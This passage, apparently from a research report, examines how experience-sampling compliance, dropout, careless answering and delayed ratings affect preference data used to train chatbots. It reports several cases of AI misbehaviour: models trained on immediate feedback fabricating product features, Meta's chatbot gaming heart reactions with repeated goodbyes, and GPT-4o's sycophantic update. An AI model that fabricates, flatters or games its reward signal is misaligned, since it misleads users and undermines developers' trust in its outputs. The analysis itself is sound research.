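Bouchan and colleagues found a lower response rate, 63%, in their own study, which sent 626 adults in four European countries an average of 11.5 prompts a day for a week. Age, sex and employment made no clear difference to the rate. iPhone owners answered 69% of prompts and Android owners 60%, possibly because some prompts never arrived, so participants may not have chosen to skip every prompt they left unanswered.

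At 63%, Marta would fill in about 57 of her ninety forms. If the reports are independent and the intraclass correlation is 0.25, as before, the reliability of her average would fall only from 0.97 to 0.95. The number of missing forms therefore matters much less than which ones are missing.

### Missing a prompt and leaving a study

A person can refuse to join a study, skip prompts while staying in it, or leave it altogether. In a meta-analysis of studies of young people, Drexl treats these as three separate problems. Many researchers report only skipped prompts. Williams and colleagues could find or calculate dropout for just half of their data sets.

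Studies disagree about whether compliance falls over time. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues estimated in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden* that a woman who received a 30-question form three times a day had a 91% chance of completing it on the first day and an 84% chance on the fourteenth. In Bouchan and colleagues' study, compliance stayed between 61% and 69% all week, but they cite another study in which it fell from 63% to 23% in seven days. Across the 488 studies in *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), compliance tended to be lower in studies with more days and more prompts.

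In *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, Cook, Walker and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies lasting from two weeks to 16 months, with 454 participants in total, mostly older adults. The response rate rose very slightly over time, but far fewer people were still providing data by the end.

Dropout alone can raise average compliance. Suppose 50 people answer 90% of their prompts and another 50 answer 60%, for an average of 75%. If 40 people from the second group leave, the average among the remaining 60 rises to 85%, although nobody has become more diligent. The researchers now receive only 51% of the answers they would get if all 100 people stayed and answered every prompt.

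### Asking more often or asking more questions

Among healthy adults, Williams and colleagues found compliance of 87% in studies with one to three prompts a day, 77% with four or five, and 79% with six or more. Compliance was 63% when each prompt had more than 26 questions, compared with 79% to 84% for shorter forms. But only four data sets had forms that long, and the studies differed in many other ways. Experiments that vary one feature at a time give better evidence.

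Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to answer 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day for two weeks, the same design as in their work on reactivity. Students given the longer form found it more burdensome, completed fewer prompts and said they paid less attention. The number of prompts a day made no clear difference to any of these. But students with more prompts could also earn more, up to 80 euros instead of 40, which may have made up for the extra interruptions. The only two students who dropped out had been assigned 60 questions nine times a day, and both said it took too much time.

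Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, offered students the same pay whatever their schedule. In an experiment with 313 German students, those prompted nine times a day felt more burdened than those prompted three times a day, but answered a similar share of prompts (68% and 71%). In a second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 questions three times a day, and compliance was again similar (75% for the short form and 72% for the long one). These students had 45 minutes to start each form, so they could more easily finish a conversation first than Eisele and colleagues' students, who had 90 seconds.

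The experiments suggest that a developer can prompt students quite often without losing many answers, but should keep the forms short. Marta's three questions are easily short enough. The 57-statement values questionnaire from *AI and My Values* would be about as long as Eisele and colleagues' longer form, and she would have to complete it three times a day.

### One question on a watch

Some researchers have shortened each self-report to a single question. In *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Using Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Ponnada, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe simple questions that people answer with one tap on a smartwatch. *Investigating Microtemporal Processes Underlying Health Behavior Adoption and Maintenance* gives the example "Feeling stressed?", with the options yes, sort of and no.

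*Feasibility and usability of microinteraction ecological momentary assessment using a smartwatch* describes a four-week pilot in which Intille and colleagues gave 19 people such questions. Their compliance was 76%, or 88% without two outliers, which was higher than in a group that answered longer surveys on a phone. Eisele and colleagues point out that the groups differed in device, number of prompts and survey length, so we can't tell which of these helped. The watch group also found the prompts more disruptive.

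The results are less encouraging over longer periods, when people drop out even if each question takes only one tap. A later study of 81 young adults reported compliance of 67% over at least six months. *Smartwatch-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment for High-Temporal-Density, Longitudinal Measurement of Alcohol Use (AlcoWatch)* still had 65% of its participants at week 12. For comparison, it cites a knee pain study by Beukenhorst and colleagues that asked only four or five questions a day. Compliance in that study fell from about 75% to 45% by week 12, and only 42% of participants were still active at the end of 13 weeks.

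*Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* (Ponnada, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest record. Over a year, participants received four watch questions an hour on 270 days and hourly phone surveys, in four-day bursts, on another 96. The analysis covers 177 people and 1.37 million watch questions, about 7,700 per person. Some people completed the year, some withdrew after six months, and staff removed others after six months because they had answered too few phone surveys. The study shows that some people will keep to this schedule for six months or more, but they may not be typical.

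A watch could display the question "Was honesty important just now?" to Marta, but learning whether honesty mattered more than kindness in the same conversation would take at least two questions. If she answered about one value at ten o'clock and the other at a quarter past, the difference could reflect what she was doing at each time. Choosing the value at random for each prompt would even this out over hundreds of prompts and make her averages comparable, but her answers would still never show how she weighed the two values when they conflicted.

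### When silence depends on the answer

Suppose Marta's form also asks how much rest matters to her, from 0 to 10. She is stressed at 40% of prompts, when rest matters 6, and calm at the other 60%, when it matters 3. Her true average is 4.2:

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2

But she answers only half of the prompts that reach her when she is stressed, and 90% of those that reach her when she is calm. Out of every 100 prompts, she answers 20 while stressed and 54 while calm. Her recorded average is:

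(20 × 6 + 54 × 3) / 74 = 3.8

She answers 74% of the prompts, which looks respectable. If the importance of doing good work is always 4 for her, work averages higher than rest in her recorded answers, although rest matters more to her on average.

If she had missed prompts only because her phone's battery died at random, the average would not be biased. It is biased because whether she responds is related to the answer she would have given. A researcher who knew when she was stressed, perhaps from her calendar, could bring the average back to 4.2 by weighting each stressed answer by 1/0.5 and each calm one by 1/0.9.

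The correction fails if whether she answers also depends on something the calendar doesn't show. Suppose rest matters 8 in half of her stressed moments and 4 in the other half, and she answers 20% of the prompts in the worse half and 80% in the milder half. She still answers half of her stressed prompts, but those answers average 4.8 instead of 6. The correction gives 3.7, and her answers wouldn't reveal the error.

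Published response rates by time of day suggest that some of these biases are small. In Bouchan and colleagues' study, compliance was 64% in the morning, 63% in the afternoon and 58% in the evening. If Marta would rate the importance of helping at 3.5 in the evenings, when she cooks for her father, and 2.5 earlier in the day, then with one prompt in each period, this pattern of compliance would lower her average for helping by only about 0.02. In Cook and colleagues' study, by contrast, older participants answered most often in the evening. Cook and colleagues also found that people answered slightly more often when they had been at home, so their reports could miss some of the encounters with strangers in which honesty matters.

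Much less is known about what people were feeling when they didn't answer. Students in the study by Eisele and colleagues missed 2,366 prompts but later gave reasons for only 273. In 70% of those cases they said they couldn't respond, and in 7% they said they were too stressed. The low figure for stress is only mildly reassuring, because nearly nine-tenths of the missed prompts have no explanation, and students who said they "couldn't respond" could have been in a quiet lecture or a family crisis.

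### Who is left to learn from

The same arithmetic applies to a population when some people drop out. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) examined missed responses and dropout in mental health research. According to C4TBH's summary of its 79 studies, all-female samples had 18% higher compliance and 12% higher retention than all-male samples. People without a psychiatric diagnosis also answered more and stayed longer than people with one. Bouchan and colleagues found no difference in compliance between men and women, so a developer can't assume that the same groups will be missing from every study.

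Differences in what people want matter most to a developer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer frank replies and half prefer gentle ones. The chatbot is already rather frank, so users who prefer frankness are more likely to keep using and rating it. After three months, 60% of the users who prefer frankness still take part, and they answer 90% of their prompts. Only 30% of those who prefer gentleness remain, and they answer 60% of theirs.

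Of every 1,000 users who started, 300 who prefer frankness now give 270 answers per round, and 150 who prefer gentleness give 90, so 75% of the answers favor frankness. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would score the frank reply 1.1 points higher than the gentle one, although the original users were evenly split. Retraining the chatbot on these ratings would make it even franker and might drive away more of the people who already found it too blunt.

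Giving equal weight to each person who stayed would help only a little. Frankness would still win 67% of the time, because the people who left have no answers to weight. The developer could do better by comparing first-week answers from people who stayed with first-week answers from people who later left. If the leavers had preferred gentler replies from the start, the developer could give more weight to similar people who stayed.

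This comparison is less useful if people left because their preferences had changed, since their early answers wouldn't show the change. It also requires data from the people who left, but the kidney study analysed only those who completed at least three sessions.

### Whether faster answers are careless answers

People who stay in a study also answer faster over time. In Stone's data, 706 adults received a total of 22,531 prompts, up to 42 each in a week. Their response times fell by 32% over the week, steeply over the first nine prompts and more slowly afterwards.

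This pattern looks more like practice than boredom. People learn the buttons and the questions within a day or two, whereas I would expect boredom to build more gradually. Marta's faster answers can be just as good if she no longer needs to read every word to understand the form.

In another study that Stone cites, the share of extremely fast responses, a sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in a week. Even if 8% of Marta's forms were random taps on her four-point scale, her average for honesty would fall only from 3.2 to about 3.14. Random answers would have to be much more common to distort an average seriously.

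Researchers can test for carelessness more directly by comparing reports with something a device can measure. Stone cites a study in which adolescents' reports of their time on social media matched their measured use less closely over time. But Stone also cites a 2025 comparison by Hernandez and colleagues, which found faster responses with little change in quality.

In Eisele and colleagues' two-week study, students did not report paying less attention over time. On four of the days, the researchers also hid among the questions an instruction to choose "not at all", and students got it wrong only 19 times out of 528. This check catches people who don't read the questions, but not someone who reads "how important was it to be honest" and gives her usual answer without thinking about the past fifteen minutes.

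### When carelessness looks like stability

A developer has some chance of noticing when a person taps random answers, because she looks inconsistent, but a person who taps the same number every time looks more consistent than someone who answers carefully.

Cook and colleagues measured this second habit by counting how often people's answers about mental sharpness, tiredness and stress fell within 0.2 points of their own most common answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. More than half of the answers fell within that range. The share rose from the first half of a study to the second, and the answers became less varied, though people responded as often as before. The paper reports the rise as 0.022 in one place and 0.22 in another, so only its direction is clear.

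Cook and colleagues call identical repeated answers careless, but a person who feels calm every day will also give the same answer every day. The drop in variation is stronger evidence of carelessness than repetition alone, though it could also mean people had learned to judge their states more accurately and were guessing less.

Hasselhorn and colleagues' second experiment helps to separate these explanations because it randomly assigned students to the short or long form. On questions that appeared in both forms, mood ratings varied less among students who answered 82 questions than among those who answered 33 (a variance of 1.00 compared with 1.19). The link between students' moods and how outgoing they had just been was also weaker in the long-form group. There is no reason to think this group led calmer lives, so they were probably answering with less thought. Yet the researchers had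 removed only 26 of 8,611 forms for contradictory mood ratings. People who answer a little less carefully can therefore give less varied answers without failing an obvious check.

Suppose Marta answers her first 45 forms carefully, averaging 3.2 for honesty and 2.9 for helping, then taps 3 for everything on the other 45. Her averages for the month become 3.1 and 2.95, which halves the gap between them. Her identical answers in the second half of the month also make her values look perfectly steady and equally important to her.

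If many people give their usual answer without thinking, the standard statistics improve. With the variances used earlier, if everyone did this at half of all prompts, the variance within people would fall from 0.75 to about 0.375 and the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.40. The form would seem more reliable although half the answers contained no new information. The averages would still be roughly right if each person's usual answer matched her lasting level, but not if it only reflected where her thumb rested on the screen.

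A developer could look for careless answering by checking whether answers still change with events. Even someone with very stable values should find that helping matters more at some times than at others. If Marta gives helping a 3 during the night at the hospital with her father and another 3 while doing her tax return, she has probably stopped reading the question.

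## How immediate and later ratings of AI systems differ

Even someone who reads every question carefully may rate the same chatbot differently a week later. Suppose Marta asks a shopping chatbot for a printer that can print shipping labels, and buys the one it recommends. She rates the chatbot 5 out of 5 that evening and 2 out of 5 the following week. She may have discovered that the printer can't print labels. She may have tired of the chatbot's jokes, which she enjoyed the first time. Or a week of using the chatbot may have changed what she wants, from a friendly chat to a quick, blunt answer.

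| Why the later rating differs | What changed | Is the later rating a better guide? |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | What Marta knows | Usually, if the facts are right and the result wasn't just luck |
| Fading novelty | How the same chatbot feels to use | For regular use, yes; for a single conversation, no |
| A changed person | What Marta wants | Only if there is some other reason to trust the change |

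The best reason to trust the later rating is that Marta has learned new facts. She wanted a label printer all along, and her 5 was based on a mistake. If she has just grown tired of the jokes, both ratings were accurate when she gave them, and neither reveals much about her values. If Marta herself has changed, someone still has to decide whether to follow her earlier or later preference, and collecting more ratings won't answer that question.

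### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Raters in RLHF usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for raising people's hopes. They distinguish foresight value, which is how well a person expects things to turn out after talking to the AI, from hindsight value, which is how well they can really be expected to turn out. Both come from the same formula, where P is the probability of an outcome and U is how good it would be for the person:

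value = Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome)

Foresight value uses the person's own beliefs as the probabilities, and the AI may have just influenced those beliefs. Hindsight value uses probabilities from a separate model of the world that does not depend on what the AI said.

Suppose a suitable printer is worth 1 to Marta, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The chatbot persuades her that the printer has a 90% chance of printing labels, so its foresight value is 0.8. The real chance is 30%, so its hindsight value is −0.4, and she would do better to buy nothing. By sounding more certain, the chatbot could raise the foresight value towards 1 without improving the hindsight value. If developers train the chatbot on ratings given at this point in the conversation, they reward it for sounding certain.

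Liang and colleagues tested this by training small language models to advise customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, chose what to buy and supplied all the feedback used in training. A purchase scored −1 in "true utility" if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

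One model, Llama-2-7B, learned from feedback that the simulated customers gave before they knew how their purchase had turned out. Their satisfaction climbed to about 4.9 out of 5, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the customers gave feedback after learning whether the product had the feature they needed, satisfaction reached only about 3.8, but true utility rose to 0.18. Training on the immediate feedback taught the model to make things up. In one conversation, it recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product details didn't specify a resolution.

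The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and randomly gave them one of two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
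|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to avoid the worse chatbot. The session took about five minutes, so neither boredom nor a change of values can explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The researchers had also told participants what to look for, which kept their goal fixed. The drop is therefore a very clear case of ratings changing because participants learned new facts.

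Choosing a television is also an easy case, because nobody spent their own money and people can check whether a television has 8K resolution. If a chatbot advises Marta to be frank with her brother, she will have no product specification to check a week later to see whether the advice was right.

The simulated customers seem to have been reasonable stand-ins for people choosing televisions. In a separate check, 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. But with only ten scenarios, a true agreement rate of 80% would still produce ten matches about 11% of the time. A majority vote also doesn't show how many people disagreed, and the check provides no evidence about subjects on which people's values differ.

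### When the later rating is still wrong

A hindsight rating can reflect only what the rater has learned by then. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the more expensive one and got the racks, so learning whether the purchase met the requirement would not have exposed the false claim. Many of Marta's later ratings would have the same limitation, because people seldom find out about options a chatbot didn't mention.

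Luck can also mislead raters. Suppose a chatbot suggests a repair that works 80% of the time, and Marta's attempt fails. She lowers her rating, though the advice was good. Hindsight value avoids this problem because it averages over all possible outcomes, while Marta's rating reflects only the one she got. To average out luck, a developer would need ratings from many people who tried the same repair, or a simulation that ran it many times.

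Simulated outcomes may be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating if its words can't influence the simulation. They got a true utility of 0.12 even when the small model simulated the outcomes of its own advice, not far below the 0.18 they got with the larger model. Their reply works for honest mistakes about products, but if the simulation wrongly assumed that people are always grateful for frank advice, training would still push the chatbot towards frankness.

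### Asking real users again two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to collect people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations on subjects such as shopping, travel and homework. When a person later opened an email on the same subject with similar wording, BITE showed them the earlier conversation and prompted them to rate it again. Seeing the conversation again should reduce the memory errors that affect most later judgements, such as giving too much weight to the most intense moments and the ending.

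Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 and raising it in eight. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. They changed their relevance rating more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were upward.

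Some participants had learned new facts. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned it had been repealed. Another raised the ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject. A third participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with everything and become more sceptical of its praise, so the measurement seems to have changed this rater's standard.

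A sample of eight shows little more than that such changes happen. Trust was the only one of five qualities whose change was statistically significant (p = 0.045, with the usual cut-off at 0.05). With five independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one result under 0.05 would be 23%. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. Twenty-nine independent changes in the same direction would give a far smaller value, so the test probably compared people rather than individual ratings, and only a few people may have produced all 29.

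Most participants were students, and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. The study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a related email, so some people may have lowered their ratings just because they were asked whether they wanted to reconsider. The arrival of an email also doesn't show that anyone had followed the chatbot's advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and 32 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often people in general lose trust.

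### A month with the same chatbot

Much better evidence on fading novelty comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model by adding a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers, to its internal calculations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and confiding in them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version for all four weeks.

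After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. The 1,996 people who began the conversations gave 37,556 ratings of each kind.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen by 0.19. Fading novelty therefore explains only about half of the change, and the rest occurred because people came to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging after a poor first impression.

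A first rating would not have shown either change. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people will like relationship-seeking behaviour less in the long run than their short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, would suggest.

The problems of repeated asking described earlier do little to weaken this conclusion. If first answers were too high, or people grew tired of the form, both groups' ratings should have moved in the same direction. Dropout doesn't explain the change either, since 91% of those who began stayed to the end and the rate was similar for every version. Nor does boredom seem to have narrowed the gap by pushing both groups' answers towards the middle of the scale, because another large gap held steady for four weeks. People with relationship-seeking versions saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points.

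Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, differed by only 0.2 points between the two kinds of AI over the month, and the difference didn't reliably change. A developer would have learned little more about which AI was more helpful from twenty rounds of ratings than from one. However, the researchers had also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and here helpfulness ratings did change. Conversations about personal matters were more engaging at first, but their helpfulness ratings fell relative to those of political conversations by about 0.28 points per session.

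Repetition reduced the friendlier AI's advantage but didn't reverse it. A developer who trained only on ratings from the twentieth session would still have a reason, though a weaker one, to make the chatbot friendlier. If both trends had continued linearly, the remaining 4-point advantage would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the study ended before then, and novelty may wear off more slowly over time. People also preferred a moderately relationship-seeking version to the most extreme one, which suggests that even at first, people don't always rate a warmer chatbot higher.

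If Marta will use a chatbot every day, her twentieth rating predicts how much she will enjoy it better than her first does. The first rating is more relevant if she will use the chatbot only once, for example at an airport. A developer does not learn from either rating whether she thinks a chatbot should claim feelings it may not have. She might have disapproved of such claims from the start but begun to enjoy them less only after a month.

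### Enjoying it less and missing it more

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as those versions were losing their appeal. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster among those with a more relationship-seeking AI. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

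Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so part of the increase may reflect the bigger loss they were being asked about rather than growing attachment. But other answers also suggest growing attachment. At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, the AI's friendliness made no clear difference to this answer a month later.

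Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can want things they don't like, as when someone keeps smoking without enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants liked the AI less as time went on but were sadder each week to stop. They estimated that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person to show this pattern. The 23% figure should not be read as a rate of addiction, because they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, and some people's feelings barely changed.

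Using a relationship-seeking AI for four weeks did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with using a colder one for the same time. This makes it harder to argue that people missed the AI because it was doing them good.

How a friendly chatbot's ratings change over time depends on the question. After a month, it has lost most of its lead when a developer asks Marta how engaging the chatbot is, but it has gained ground when the developer asks how much she would miss it. Training on these two later ratings would therefore push the chatbot in opposite directions.

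### When one conversation changes the next choice

Using an AI can also change whether people want to use one again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026, describes experiments in which Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one of the two for five minutes, regardless of the person's preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The conversation influenced both people who had initially wanted an AI and those who had wanted a human.

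Most of the difference between the two groups seems to come from the people who talked to a stranger, who became more willing to choose a human next time. Among these 415 people, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. Among the 529 people who talked to the AI, the share barely rose from about 68%. The questions before and after were not identical, so this comparison is rough, but it makes the result look less like evidence that talking to the AI won people over.

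Preferences probably changed partly because people learned something new. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02), though no more supportive. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected (d = 0.91). But each group learned about only one of the options. The groups were similar, and their later preferences differed because of random assignment, so there is little reason to treat either group's preference as the better guide. It would be more informative to ask people who had tried both.

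Existing preferences also influenced the ratings. People rated the AI's support clearly above a stranger's only if they had chosen the AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. If Marta rates a supportive reply 3 and her brother rates a similar one 5, the difference may come from what each of them wanted before the conversation.

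In a longer study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both. The change depended on what people had talked about with ChatGPT.

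| Assigned conversation topics | Would choose an AI at the start | Would choose an AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the topics were randomly assigned, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations, and not just practice with ChatGPT, made people more willing to confide in it. However, the groups differed by 11 percentage points at the start, which random assignment would rarely produce with more than 300 people in each. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the group assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but the people who left might also have responded differently to the month of conversations.

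The study measured whom people said they would choose to talk to, not whom they later confided in. Suppose Marta, who is in the personal group, now says she would rather talk to ChatGPT than to her brother. She may have found that it helps her think, or she may have got out of the habit of calling him. Her new answer would be the same in both cases, but only the first gives a developer much reason to act on it.

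### What companies learned from quick reactions

Companies have already trained chatbots on their users' immediate reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that users can add to its chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot on that model's scores, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

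In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. It became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say "bye" more often, because messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People often add one to the last message of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. A version that gave hearts a third as much weight received 9.7% more of them without the repeated goodbyes.

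Hearts are also rare. Users add them to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. When a message has no heart, a developer can't tell whether the user disliked the reply, felt indifferent or never noticed the button.

Han and colleagues argue that hearts indicate lasting satisfaction because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation between users, and people who like a product tend both to react to it and to come back. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the live test increased the share of replies with a heart by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The chatbot's goodbyes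 show that training can easily add hearts without adding anything people value.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

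OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers.

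This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, not an experiment. The update made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, the case shows that favourable first reactions can outweigh a correct warning. Similarly, people in the shopping study rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until they learned the outcome.

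OpenAI responded by promising to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction. If it measures whether people keep coming back, a chatbot that people enjoy less but miss more will score well. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer an optional mode and judge it by later outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals, which would give a flattering chatbot less credit for being missed.

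Their paper makes an argument without testing it in an experiment, and it acknowledges that later ratings are hard to trace to particular replies. If Marta regrets a decision after a month of conversations, perhaps hundreds of replies could have contributed to that regret, and the developer has only one late rating to go on. A thumbs-up is a poor measure of what she values, but it identifies the reply she was rating.

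## How continuous elicitation could separate values from passing states

Before training a chatbot on Marta's answers, a developer needs to know why they change. Her values may have changed, or she may be tired, may be using a new standard for "honest", or may have hired an assistant to deal with customers. No single question can distinguish between these explanations, but a few fairly easy checks can rule some of them out.

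Suppose the developer starts again and prompts Marta three times a day for one week in each of January, April, July and October. That makes 84 forms, slightly fewer than the 90 she filled in over a single month. She still reports on the past fifteen minutes, as participants did in Skimina and colleagues' study in Poland.

### Questions that stay the same and questions that change

Once a week for four weeks, Marta answers an anchor question. She reads the same short description of a shopkeeper who tells a customer about a cheaper repair, and rates how important honesty seems to be to him. The description stays the same, so if her rating falls from 4 to 3, she has probably become stricter about what deserves a 4. If she still gives him a 4 but her ratings of her own conversations fall, something about her or her work has probably changed.

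She also chooses between the same two chatbot replies each time, one frank and one kind. Ghafouri and colleagues propose this test for non-attitudes. They think even a small set of repeats would help, but don't specify how small it can be.

On a random half of her forms, Marta reports how important it was "not to mislead anyone" instead of "to be honest". If honesty ranks first among her values with one wording and last with the other, the developer shouldn't treat either ranking as hers. But neither check would catch someone who always takes "honest" to mean "blunt". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. It would be less work to have Marta write a sentence once a week about what she had in mind when she answered.

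### Comparing Marta with people asked at other times

Marta's own record can't show what she would have answered if nobody had been asking her. For that, the developer needs other people.

The developer can randomly assign each user in one group to start in January, April or July. In July, some people will be answering for the first time while Marta is in her third week of prompts. If the newcomers rate honesty higher, the likely cause is initial elevation. A news story about dishonest repair shops can't explain the gap, because both groups would have seen it. Shrout and colleagues used this design for their student panel. *Preliminary evidence for the factor structure, concurrent validity, and construct validity*, which uses data from the same panel, describes how 870 students joined in randomly assigned months (October, December or February) and were all invited to a final survey in April.

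Random start dates are less useful for detecting slow effects, since late starters soon become regular participants too. So the developer also keeps a group that gets only two forms in January and two in October, and ignores the first of each pair in case its answers are inflated. If people on the full schedule end the year caring more about honesty than this group does, the prompts probably changed them. In health research, *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* reviewed comparisons between people who had been measured and people who hadn't, and an expert group then wrote 14 recommendations for designing trials.

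These comparisons would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They also reveal only average effects. In *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design to Dissociate Retest Effects*, Tamburri, McDowell and MacDonald (2022) point out this limitation in similar designs from research on ageing.

### Why more prompts can't replace more weeks

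To see why the developer spreads the prompts over four bursts, suppose that people's single ratings of honesty have a total variance of 1. Lasting differences between people account for 0.25. Another 0.10 reflects the particular week, such as one when somebody's father is ill. The remaining 0.65 varies from prompt to prompt. With B bursts and N reports in total, the lasting share of the variance in people's averages is:

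lasting share = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10/B + 0.65/N)

With forty reports in one burst, the momentary part shrinks to 0.65/40, or about 0.016. The 0.10 doesn't shrink, because all forty reports come from the same week, so the lasting share is 0.25/0.366, or 68%. Even an unlimited number of reports in that week would raise it only to 0.25/0.35, or 71%. If the developer splits the forty reports into two bursts of twenty, the share rises to 79%.

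| Schedule | Total reports | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|
| One burst of 40 | 40 | 68% |
| One burst, unlimited reports | Unlimited | 71% |
| Two bursts of 20 | 40 | 79% |
| Four bursts of 10 | 40 | 86% |
| Eight bursts of 5 | 40 | 90% |
| Four bursts of 70 | 280 | 90% |

The Spearman-Brown formula would give the forty reports from a single week a reliability of 96%, because one week of data can't separate the 0.10 from the 0.25. A developer who relied on the formula would think those forty reports were enough.

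The last schedule in the table comes from a real study of adults in the Bronx, described in *The Effects of Stress on Cognitive Aging, Physiology and Emotion (ESCAPE) Project*. Participants answer up to five times a day in four 14-day bursts over about three years. With these invented variances, eight bursts of five reports each would measure lasting differences about as well.

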